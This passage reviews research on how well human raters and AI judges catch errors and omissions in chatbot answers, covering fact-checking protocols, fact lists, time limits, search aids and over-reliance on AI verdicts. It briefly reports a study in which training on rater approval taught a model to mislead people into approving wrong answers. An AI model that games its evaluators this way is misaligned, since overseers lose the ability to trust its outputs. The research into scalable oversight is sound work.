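Fact-checkers also agreed well in Min and colleagues' study, where they compared claims with Wikipedia and labelled each one supported, unsupported or irrelevant. Pairs of fact-checkers gave the same label to 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web. Correcting these rates for chance, using the overall share of each label, gives kappas of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73.

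About 70% of the disagreements concerned debatable facts, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman counts as a producer because he produced one music video. Another 21% were annotators' mistakes. An experimenter can avoid planting debatable errors but can't remove every debatable claim from the rest of the answer, and raters who object to those claims will seem to raise false alarms.

Claims that fact-checkers mark as unsupported may be true. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 such claims from Perplexity AI and found 10% had been mislabelled, typically because the supporting information was on a Wikipedia page other than the person's own. They also searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found three were correct. If raters are asked to flag whatever the source doesn't confirm, the experimenter needs to make sure the source confirms every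 correct claim in the test.

### Checking only part of an answer

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether raters could save time by judging a random half of the clauses. The scores ranked the summaries in much the same order as full checking did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between raters rose by 30–40%.

Checking only some of the claims is a poor way to find planted errors. If an answer contains one false claim and a rater sees a random half of the claims, there is a 50% chance the rater never sees the false one. Giving three raters different random halves raises the chance that at least one sees it to 87.5%. But the chance that at least two see it is still only 50%, so a rule that requires two flags would miss half the errors even if the raters never made a mistake. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may work badly when errors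 are few. Their summaries had many errors, but an answer from a better model may have only one.

No form of claim-by-claim checking finds missing content on its own, because an omission leaves no claim to judge.

### Time and cost

In Krishna and colleagues' test with planted errors, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause. The first five clauses took about 116 seconds each because raters were still getting to know the story. At 41 seconds each, 30 claims would take about 21 minutes. For whole-summary ratings of biomedical papers, Krishna and colleagues recommended 15 minutes to read the paper and five minutes for each of three summaries. Judging a summary clause by clause might take around four times as long as rating it whole, not counting time spent on the source. The comparison is rough because the documents and raters were different.

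Fact-checking against an encyclopedia costs more per claim than many rating jobs pay per answer. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check one biography of 111 to 155 words, containing 26 to 41 claims on average, or 10 to 15 cents per claim. At their rates of $15 to $25 an hour, that covers about 10 to 16 minutes of work. They kept the cost down by having a language model draft the claims, giving each worker three biographies of the same person, and using a single fact-checker for 90% of the material. Checking 1,000 answers this way would cost about $4,000, or $12,000 if using three fact-checkers per answer tripled the whole cost.

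The *STORYSUMM* annotators received $100 each for 96 summaries, so sentence checking by three people cost about $3 per summary. They had only a short story to consult and didn't need to search for evidence.

Wang and colleagues' full procedure is slower. Annotators spent 15 to 30 minutes on an answer of 50 to 150 words when a tool drafted the claims and retrieved evidence for them. Without the tool, an answer of 120 words took about an hour and a half, and one of 400 words took more than four hours. By comparison, the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study typically spent less than three minutes on two answers.

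These times include work that a rating protocol could leave out, such as correcting false claims and rewriting the answer. But the annotators were researchers familiar with fact-checking, and ordinary raters might need longer. Annotators also had to search for more evidence than the tool provided for 222 of the 661 claims worth checking, about a third.

Skipping unimportant claims would save little of this time. Wang and colleagues had annotators grade the importance of all 678 claims in their 94 answers, and only 32 fell into the lowest grade.

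## Finding what an answer leaves out

Claim-by-claim checking can't find an *omission*, a failure to include something the answer should contain. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to renew a passport before a trip next month. The answer correctly describes the form, the photo and the fee, but leaves out that renewal takes six weeks. A rater who checks every claim will mark them all true.

To find omissions reliably, raters need to know what the answer should have included. One procedure is to list those facts first and then check for them:

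1. List the facts that the question or a source document requires, without looking at the answer.
2. Check whether the answer contains each fact, and record a verdict for each one.
3. Combine the verdicts, for instance by rejecting the answer if a critical fact is missing.

Raters can check whether an answer gives the processing time much more easily than whether anything is missing, because the second question requires them to think of processing times themselves. Listing the required facts before reading the answer also matters, since someone who has just read a fluent answer may list only what it covers. People can still disagree about which facts are required, but they can settle this before rating begins.

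The most detailed evidence for this method comes from tests of AI judges rather than people. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted omissions and other errors in clinical notes and tested whether AI judges could find them. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed one of the two methods that did best.

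### Removing a fact from a clinical note

The notes were the kind written by AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a conversation with a patient. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors.

Clinicians' notes were a poor guide to what a complete note should contain. Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 of them with transcripts of the consultations, and it found at least one important discrepancy in every note. The model applied a strict standard, and some of the notes were deliberately brief. Even so, the team listed the required facts from the transcripts instead, then repaired the clinicians' notes to match and used them as the clean twins.

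Deleting a fact from a clean note was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A diagnosis might appear in both the history and the plan, for example. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 (44%) failed verification by a panel of language models. The panel found that 29 of the failed notes still contained the fact, 28 no longer read naturally, and 18 had lost other information. Some notes had more than one of these problems. Some targets were also hard to remove because they combined several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history. Anyone planting omissions in chatbot answers should therefore remove one simple fact at a time and search the rest of the answer for restatements.

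The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each a clean note and a copy with one planted error. Fox and colleagues used 495 pairs in the main tests. In 202 of these, the error was added or altered content. The other 293 had omissions, of which 150 removed the fact completely, 86 left a fragment of it, and 57 left it stated elsewhere in the note.

### What the AI judges caught

Fox and colleagues first tested eight ordinary designs for an AI judge that read the transcript and the note. The judge checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and judged the note either once or eight times.

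Each design's score is how often it ranked the flawed note below the clean version, counting a tie as half. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where guessing would score 0.50. Two of the designs gave similar results with a judge from another model family.

A developer checking a new note has no error-free version to compare it with, so the more practical test is to show a judge one note at a time and measure how often it flags flawed notes and clean ones. The table compares two of the ordinary designs with two methods that list facts first. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

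| Method | Omissions caught | Clean notes flagged | d′ | Ranking score, omissions | Ranking score, added or altered content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Score for accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| List facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
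| Single prompt to list facts, then check them | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The yes/no judge caught the most omissions, but mainly because it flagged so many notes. Both methods that listed facts first were much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Their d′ values are almost the same, which suggests that the single prompt caught more omissions than the other mainly because it had a lower threshold for flagging a note. These values are imprecise because the two methods flagged only three and seven of the 112 clean notes.

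In the step-by-step method, one language model listed about 39 facts per consultation without seeing the note. Another model removed weak or duplicate facts and graded the rest by importance. The judge then checked whether the note contained each remaining fact. The method flagged a note if any critical fact was missing.

The single prompt came from GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work better. Under this prompt, the judge had to list the transcript's facts, check the note for each one, and give a score out of 10. This worked poorly at first, with the judge catching 23.0% of omissions and flagging 21.9% of clean notes. The judge reached the figures in the table only when the team gave it more room to reason before answering and flagged every note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

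Telling the judge to report omissions also helped a little. The prompt for Composo's existing judge stated that omissions were not errors, and the judge caught 16.4% of them. Deleting that statement didn't help, but an explicit instruction to report important omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes under each of the three wordings, so the instruction seems to have improved discrimination (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5), though much less than listing facts did.

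### Why each fact needs its own verdict

Giving a judge the list of facts without asking for a verdict on each one brought only part of the benefit. On a subset of 131 omission pairs, a judge that gave the note one overall score had a ranking score of 0.57. Adding the list to its prompt raised this to 0.63, and also requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. A protocol for human raters should therefore probably require an answer for every item, because someone with a list can still skim it and give an overall impression.

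The rule for combining the verdicts matters as much as it does in claim-by-claim checking. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with omissions contained 92.9%, so averaging the verdicts hardly separates the two groups. In the same subset, rejecting notes that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, compared with 7.6% for rejecting notes with a low average. Each rule flagged 2.1% of clean notes.

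The stricter rule works only if the list is short or someone has graded the facts by importance. Fox and colleagues checked about 62 ungraded facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them, which included 98.7% of the clean notes. Even with graded facts, applying the rule to facts of medium importance as well as critical ones raised detection to 59.0% but flagged 35.7% of clean notes, since a good note leaves out many minor details.

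People and models can disagree about which facts are critical. Two language models that graded the same details without guidance had a kappa of 0.18. With written definitions and examples, kappa was 0.66, though this comparison used a different pair of models and more items. A physician on the team later regraded ten of the missing facts that had led the method to flag a note. Without seeing the model's grades, the physician called only one critical but thought all ten mattered.

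### What the method costs and where it fails

The step-by-step method was worse at detecting added errors. Its ranking score for added or altered content was 0.66, below all eight ordinary designs. A note can contain every required fact and also an invented symptom, which doesn't lower the count of facts present. This method therefore needs a separate accuracy check. The single prompt scored 0.98 and cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the step-by-step method.

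Neither method could reliably detect the removal of a fact that still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of the 57 such notes, the step-by-step method flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a doctor might not look for it. In a chatbot's answer, a fact can often appear anywhere, so the 150 complete removals are probably a better guide to detecting omissions there. The single prompt caught 53% of those.

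Part of the step-by-step method's success could come from its similarity to the benchmark, which Fox and colleagues also built by listing facts from transcripts. They tried to rule this out with a cruder method that used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, and it ranked omission pairs about as well. They also chose ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. A physician who didn't know which judgment came from which method agreed with the step-by-step method every time, but the physician was an author of the study.

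Real notes were harder to classify than the benchmark's clean twins and planted errors. Fox and colleagues ran the methods on 261 notes by three commercial scribes, including 87 with omissions that a panel had verified. The step-by-step method flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the notes in which the panel had found nothing. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed. But real notes leave out many details without being deficient, so a developer would have to reset the threshold on their own material. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions, at a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

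### How often physicians notice omissions

There is much less evidence on people. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to the PCMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician saw 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Biro and colleagues then checked whether the edits removed the errors.

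According to the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, so 25% to 35% succeeded. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. People may therefore miss omissions about as often as other mistakes, while the AI judges were much worse at omissions.

However, the experiment was too small to establish that the two rates are equal. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 47%. With only four flawed drafts, the result also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Counting corrected errors doesn't measure the false alarm rate and may understate how many errors the physicians noticed.

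People may catch more omissions when they have the source to check against. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians with the source document found 50.4% of omissions, and they consider that figure optimistic. In another study, 12 radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, but a missing word often visibly breaks the sentence. The physicians editing patient messages had no source document and had to work out for themselves what a good reply should include.

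### Using a list with human raters

Fox and colleagues tested the list only on AI judges, and Biro and colleagues didn't vary the protocol, so neither study shows whether listing facts first helps people. It plausibly would, because a list reminds raters of facts they might not think to look for. People might improve less than AI judges did if they already notice omissions as well as they notice other errors.

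A list could also draw human raters' attention away from false statements, as it seems to have done in the step-by-step method. This may not happen, since the software reviewers described earlier, who searched for one class of fault, were no worse at finding other kinds. Researchers could check by planting both omissions and false statements in answers, then comparing raters who use the list with raters who answer only "Is anything important missing?"

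As with scenarios, the person who writes the list for such a test should not know which facts the experimenter plans to remove. If the list doesn't cover a planted omission, that omission still counts as a miss, just as an error does when it is lost in splitting an answer into claims.

Checking an answer against a list of 38 facts would take a rater about 26 minutes at the pace of Krishna and colleagues' raters, not counting the time needed to make the list. The actual time may be lower, because checking whether an answer mentions a fact should usually be quicker than checking whether a claim is true. A developer could save more time by having a model draft the list and asking raters to check only the critical facts.

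## Giving raters more time

Claim-by-claim checking and lists of required facts both slow raters down, so part of any gain in detection could come from the extra time alone. If so, a developer could keep a simple rating form and give raters longer to complete it. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from studies of people reading stories and eyewitness accounts. It suggests that extra time helps raters who would otherwise run out of time or who have something to compare the answer with, and that it may do little for other raters.

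### Four ways to change the time

| Change | Failure it addresses | When it won't help |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum delay before rating | Raters skip through answers without reading them | Raters look at something else until the delay ends |
| Longer time limit | Raters run out of time before they finish checking | Raters already finish early |
| Pay by the hour instead of by the answer | Careful raters earn less than hasty ones | The company still drops raters who are slow |
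| Shorter sessions | Raters tire and catch fewer errors towards the end | Raters miss just as many errors at the start |

Timing records can help a developer tell these failures apart. Ratings that arrive faster than anyone could read the answer suggest skipping, while ratings that cluster just before the deadline suggest the limit is too short. An experimenter can check for fatigue by randomising the order of the answers and comparing detection early and late in the session.

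A minimum delay makes raters wait but doesn't ensure that they read the answers. The delay in Wu and Aji's crowd study was 20 seconds. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is long enough to read 80 words, less than half of the text in two 100-word answers.

Paying raters per answer can make careful work unaffordable. At the rate Hosking and colleagues paid their crowd workers, someone who spent six minutes on each answer would have earned £3 an hour instead of the usual £13. Hourly pay removes this penalty, but raters also lose the reward for working quickly, so they may not spend the extra minutes checking.

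Shorter sessions can add to the total time when raters work from a source, because they may have to relearn it. Krishna and colleagues' raters were much slower over the first five clauses, while they got to know the story. Relearning it in a second session could add about six minutes.

### Reading slowly and noticing errors

*Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (Tousignant, Hall and Loftus, 1986) reports an eyewitness memory experiment that tested whether slower reading helps people notice a planted error. Ninety students saw slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet. They then read a 15-sentence account of the theft on a computer, one sentence at a time, supposedly to judge its style. The account gave the victim's friend black hair, but her hair in the slides was red. Half the students were told to read as quickly as possible, and half to read slowly.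 Afterwards, an experimenter asked whether they had noticed any discrepancies between the account and the slides.

Five of the 45 slow readers (11%) mentioned the hair, and none of the fast readers did. The slow readers took a median of 10.8 seconds per sentence and the fast readers 7.5, a difference of about 50 seconds over the whole account. The numbers are small, and by an exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the instruction had made no difference. But a follow-up with 180 students supports the result. When asked later to choose the friend's hair colour, 63% of those told to read slowly were right, compared with 48% of those told to read quickly.

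Slow readers may not have become better at telling true details from false ones. The experimenter recorded only whether the student mentioned the hair, so we can't tell whether slow readers also reported more discrepancies that weren't there. Telling students to read slowly also hints that they have a reason to be careful, whereas giving them a longer time limit doesn't.

Marsh and Fazio presented stories more slowly to see whether readers would use the extra time to spot errors in them. Instead, the readers repeated more of the errors on a later general-knowledge test. They repeated fewer when they had to mark whether each sentence contained an error.

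Tousignant and colleagues had suggested an explanation that could fit both results. Readers who barely notice a false detail will probably forget it, and those who examine it critically may reject it. Readers who pay moderate attention may do worst, because they remember the detail without having questioned it. Extra time could therefore make readers more likely to retain a false statement unless they also have to judge it.

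The readers also differed in what they could compare the text with. Tousignant's students had just seen the slides, whereas people reading the stories had to recall facts they might have learned years earlier. A rater checking a chatbot's answer without a source is much like the story readers. The experiments differed in other ways too, including how they slowed people down, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

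### Why slow raters can look better than they are

In another experiment, Tousignant and colleagues let 120 students read at their own pace. Of the slower half, 12% mentioned the hair, compared with 2% of the faster half. These figures are almost the same as those from the experiment in which the researchers told people how fast to read, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of time. People who choose to read slowly may be more careful in general, which could explain both their slow reading and their better detection.

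Suppose half of a company's raters are careful, spend six minutes on each answer and catch 60% of planted errors. The rest are careless, spend two minutes and catch 20%. If everyone had to spend six minutes, but the careless raters spent the extra four on their phones, detection would stay at 40%, the average of the two groups. A manager might expect it to rise to 60%, because comparing the two groups seems to show that each extra minute adds ten percentage points.

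Catching an error can also make a rating take longer, because the rater has to mark the error and perhaps explain it, even if they noticed it at once. The same problem arises in software inspection. If a team's slower inspections turn up more defects per page, they may have been slower because there were more defects to write up. Difficulty can instead hide a real benefit of time, because raters may spend longest on confusing answers and still miss the errors in them.

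Randomly assigning raters to a short or long time limit solves these problems, provided the experimenter compares everyone assigned to each limit. Comparing only the raters who used the extra time would again select the careful ones.

A reason to be suspicious can make people read more slowly even when the time limit stays the same. Tousignant and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people warned about misinformation read more slowly and remembered the original event more accurately. They may have slowed down because they were checking what they read, so making an unsuspicious rater take just as long wouldn't necessarily produce the same checking.

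### Judging against a deadline

Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes per answer about a passage and ten minutes per program. They never varied these limits, so the raters' high error rates don't show how much harm the limits did. The three-minute limit was probably too short for many questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read. A rater could read about a fifth of a passage in three minutes, and raters used the full three minutes. Those checking programs averaged nine minutes or slightly more out of ten.

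Raters had little financial reason to use that time. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one. Raters chose between two answers, so flipping a coin would have earned them $2.25 on average. At the published error rates for one of the training methods, they averaged about $2.36 per judgment before the model's training and $2.12 afterwards, which is slightly less than guessing would have earned, for three minutes of work. A bonus for accuracy doesn't offset the incentive to rush if raters can't do much better than guessing in the time allowed.

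Unhurried ratings did not prevent the model from learning to mislead people. One of the two reward models for questions about passages was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two answers. Wen and colleagues note that such votes often come from untrained people who spend perhaps a minute on them. Training with either reward model raised approval of wrong answers by about the same amount. This is not a clean test of unhurried rating, because the two sets of ratings also differed in ways besides time, and the people who judged the trained model's answers always had three minutes.

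Raters may miss errors when they rush. Marsh and Yang describe a psychological account in which people first accept a statement as they understand it and reject it only in a second step. An interruption can prevent that second step, and a deadline might cut it short.

But haste doesn't make every kind of misjudgment worse. People tend to believe statements more readily when they have seen them before. In three experiments reported in *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) found that time pressure did not strengthen this tendency, though they had expected it to by leaving less time to recall facts. They measured how much more people believed repeated statements than new ones, so hurried people could still have missed more false statements of both kinds.

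### How long careful checking takes

Kamoi and colleagues' annotators worked unhurriedly, spending about six minutes on each response. The responses were attempts to write a mathematical problem that met several requirements, to check a claim against evidence, or to answer a question or recognise that it contained a false assumption. The prompt and response together averaged about 420 tokens, or a little over 300 words. Reading that much takes less than a minute and a half, so most of the six minutes probably went on rereading, checking and recording errors. At the same pace, a 600-word text would take nearly 12 minutes.

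Kamoi and colleagues tested how well experts could do this work on 210 of the responses. The experts' average F1 score was 95.7%, but errors were so common that flagging every response would have scored about 83%. Their detection and false-alarm rates are more informative. The published figures imply that, on GPT-4's responses, the experts caught 58 of 66 flawed ones and wrongly flagged two of 39 sound ones, for a d′ of about 2.8. They missed about one flawed response in eight, even though the material was short and needed only high-school mathematics and knowledge found in Wikipedia.

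The experts may have been accurate because they had trained on practice cases and knew that they were looking for errors, rather than because of the six minutes. Nobody did the same work in two minutes for comparison. More time also doesn't guarantee good detection. The *BMJ*'s reviewers spent nearly two hours on each manuscript but reported only about a third of its major errors.

The experts did best when they had evidence to check against, catching 21 of the 22 flawed GPT-4 responses, compared with 18 for the math problems and 19 for the knowledge questions. This is what one would expect if raters use their time better when they have a source, but a gap of two or three responses could be chance, and the tasks differed in other ways.

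### Testing time with and without a source

An experimenter could settle this by randomly assigning raters a short or long time limit and, independently, a source or no source. If time helps by itself, the longer limit should raise d′ whether or not raters have the source. If raters need something to check against, the longer limit should raise d′ mainly for those with the source. The source should be a fixed document, because raters who search freely would also differ in how well they search.

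Some of the planted errors should contradict another part of the answer, so that raters without a source also have something to check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 participants judged 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers had a wrong conclusion, but the researchers had left the reasoning before it intact, so a reader could catch the error by checking whether the conclusion followed. The experiment varied answer length, from 42 to 150 words, but not the time. Under a fixed limit, the longest answer would leave a rater less than a third as much time per word as the shortest, so an experimenter who compares time limits also has to keep answer length the same across them.

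This design needs many more judgments than comparing two time limits. In the earlier example, detecting a rise from 30% to 45% took about 326 independent judgments of flawed answers across two protocols. Showing that the benefit of extra time is 15 points larger with a source than without one would take roughly four times as many, or about 1,300.

Until someone runs such a test, extending the time limit makes most sense where raters regularly reach it. Raters who finish early probably need a specific task for the extra time, such as judging each sentence or checking it against a supplied document. Extra time alone would not help them catch a false date if they have no way to tell it is false.

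## Giving raters search and retrieved evidence

Search lets raters check statements that they can't judge from the answer or their own knowledge. It should therefore help most with errors that raters still miss when they have better instructions and extra time.

A company can let raters search, or show them passages that a program has found. It can also add an AI's explanation and verdict. In experiments on single claims, retrieved passages usually made people more accurate. Explanations with verdicts were quicker to use, but they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

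### What a search requires of the rater

To find an error by searching, a rater has to decide to check the false claim, write a useful query, choose a reliable source and compare it with the claim. Suppose a rater checks half of the false claims, finds a reliable source for 80% of those, and reads the source correctly 90% of the time. They will catch 36% of errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). A perfect search engine would raise this only to 45%, because the rater would still not check half of the false claims.

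In most of the experiments below, the researchers chose the claim, so participants didn't have to decide what to check. The results therefore probably overstate how much search would help someone rating a whole answer.

The wording of a search query can also mislead a rater. Suppose an answer says that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1921, when she won it in 1911. A search for "Marie Curie 1921" brings up her tour of the United States that year, and a hurried rater might take the matching name and date as confirmation. A search for "Marie Curie Nobel Prizes" would show the correct date.

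Choosing a source is a skill that people can learn. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) describe earlier research in which journalists assessed an article by looking for outside information about it and its author, while college students and even history professors relied more on the article itself. Students searched and reasoned better after two 75-minute training sessions.

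### Experiments that compared searching with not searching

Resnick and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to rate news articles in one of three ways. One group only read the article. Another had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best they found. The third reviewed up to four links the searchers had submitted. Everyone rated how misleading the article was from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the ratings for 368 articles with ratings from four journalists.

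Resnick and colleagues found that the correlation between one worker's ratings and one journalist's was 0.46 without research and 0.52 when workers either searched for themselves or used other people's links. Two journalists' ratings correlated at 0.65, so research closed about a third of the gap. Workers also agreed with each other more, with an intraclass correlation of 0.42 without research, 0.46 with their own search and 0.51 with other people's links. The researchers paid workers $0.50 per article without research and $1 with it, to cover the extra time.

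Some of the gain could come from who stayed in the study. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only read, so the remaining searchers may have been more diligent. But 39% of those assigned to review links passed, and they matched the journalists as well as the searchers did, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The journalists had also searched, so they may have found the same pages as the workers. Because the workers rated whole articles, the study doesn't show how many false statements they noticed.

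Searching can also make people believe false stories. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, found that searching raised belief in false news by about 20%, mainly among people whose search engine returned low-quality information. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports the increase as 19% in an experiment with 3,006 people. The increase is relative, so if 30% of people would believe a false story without searching, about 36% would believe it after searching.

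Aslett and colleagues also found that searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources. Search seems to have made people more likely to believe such sources whether or not the story was true. In a planted-error test, the same effect would lower both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

Timing may explain why the two studies differ. Aslett and colleagues used recently published stories, which reliable outlets may not have covered yet. Resnick's workers rated articles in March 2020, and many of these had appeared between November and early February, so fact-checkers had had weeks to respond. With chatbot answers, search could help raters catch some errors and mislead them about others. A search for an invented person finds nothing, which should make a rater suspicious, but a search for a popular myth may find many pages that repeat it.

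Search is also a poor substitute for knowing the subject. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, despite spending an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. Guessing would score 25%, and experts scored 65%. Most claims in chatbot answers are much easier to look up, but a rater may have just as much trouble with an error in a specialised technical explanation.

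### Retrieved passages or an AI's explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared passages and AI explanations as aids to fact-checking. The study used short claims, half true and half false, that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. Eighty crowd workers, in five groups of 16, judged 20 claims each. The instructions discouraged them from searching the web, so the group that saw only the claims had to rely mostly on what they knew.

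That group was right 59% of the time. Workers who also saw ten Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time. Those who saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same passages, were right 74% of the time. Since half the claims were false, suspicion alone probably doesn't explain such a large gain. If misses and false alarms were equally common, d′ rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 with the passages.

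The explanations were quicker to use, at 1.0 minute per claim versus 2.5 for the passages. But the two kinds of help looked very different when Si and colleagues separated the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had misjudged.

| What workers saw besides the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
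| ChatGPT's explanation and verdict | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, explanation and verdict | 87% | 43% |

Workers who saw a wrong explanation did worse than guessing. This is *over-reliance*, or following an assistant's wrong judgment and so doing worse than without it. Some said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

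Showing workers arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they then did worse on claims where the single explanation would have been right. Workers shown both the passages and the explanation were not reliably more accurate than those shown only the passages, and they took 2.7 minutes per claim. Showing the evidence did not stop people from following the verdict.

The passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and workers did worse when some of it was missing. A false statement can be hard to reject when no source contradicts it directly. One worker accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times after finding only a couple of tours in the passages and no mention of eleven.

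### Google DeepMind's study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested similar kinds of help at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. The errors were natural rather than planted. Crowd workers judged each sentence with the rest of the answer in view, and the reference was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

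Even the unassisted raters could research online, so the study compares people doing their own searches with people who also had an AI's help. It can't show how much search itself adds.

The AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims and searched the web for evidence. It then selected word-for-word quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They used the majority verdict and treated the share of runs that agreed with it as the checker's confidence.

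Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Jain and colleagues reached 89.3% by keeping the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and using a majority vote of raters for the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. They chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to test it, so the gain might be smaller on new material.

None of these figures is a detection rate. If one sentence in five were false, raters could reach 75% accuracy by catching 75% of the false sentences and wrongly flagging 25% of the true ones, or by catching only 15% of the false sentences and wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. Jain and colleagues report accuracy separately for sentences that the AI judged correctly and incorrectly, but not for true and false sentences.

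### Quotations helped and verdicts misled

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with an unassisted baseline, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table gives the main results for the 280 difficult sentences, on which the AI was right only about 60% of the time.

| What raters saw besides the answer | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
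| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full analyses with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The paper also gives the baseline as 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% fits the other results better. If raters are right 71.3% of the time on the 60% of sentences that the AI judged correctly, and 61.5% of the time on the rest, their average is about 67.4%. The quotations therefore probably added about six percentage points rather than four. The 45% figure comes from a similar calculation using the published averages.

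The evidence for a gain from quotations is tentative. The p-value was 0.023, but Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a value below about 0.006. Quotations could still plausibly help more than a list of search results, since they take the rater straight to the relevant lines. Raters who saw only search results took longer per sentence than any other group. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the results, but given the extra time, they may have read them without finding what they needed.

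Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy when the AI was right and sharply lowered it when the AI was wrong, even though the screen displayed warnings in several places that the AI could be mistaken. In a planted-error test, raters who rely too much on the AI could miss a false sentence that it marks as true or flag a true sentence that it marks as false.

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus of an extra hour's pay for each hour worked if they were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus didn't reliably improve overall accuracy on the difficult sentences, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. It may have helped unassisted raters with the sentences the AI had got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%.

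Verdicts raise average accuracy only if the AI is right often enough. In Si's study, people were 8 points more accurate with explanations and verdicts than with passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations with verdicts therefore give higher average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. The same calculation for Jain's study, comparing reasoning and verdicts with quotations alone, gives a threshold of about 73%.

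Jain's AI easily passed that mark on the full set of sentences. But a rater who follows a good AI's verdict will miss the same errors as the AI, and those are the errors a developer most needs people to catch. Quotations are therefore the safer choice when human raters are meant to catch what an automatic checker misses.

### Practised raters no longer benefited

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave on all 1,918 sentences, with people from the same pool who by then had more experience. Unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

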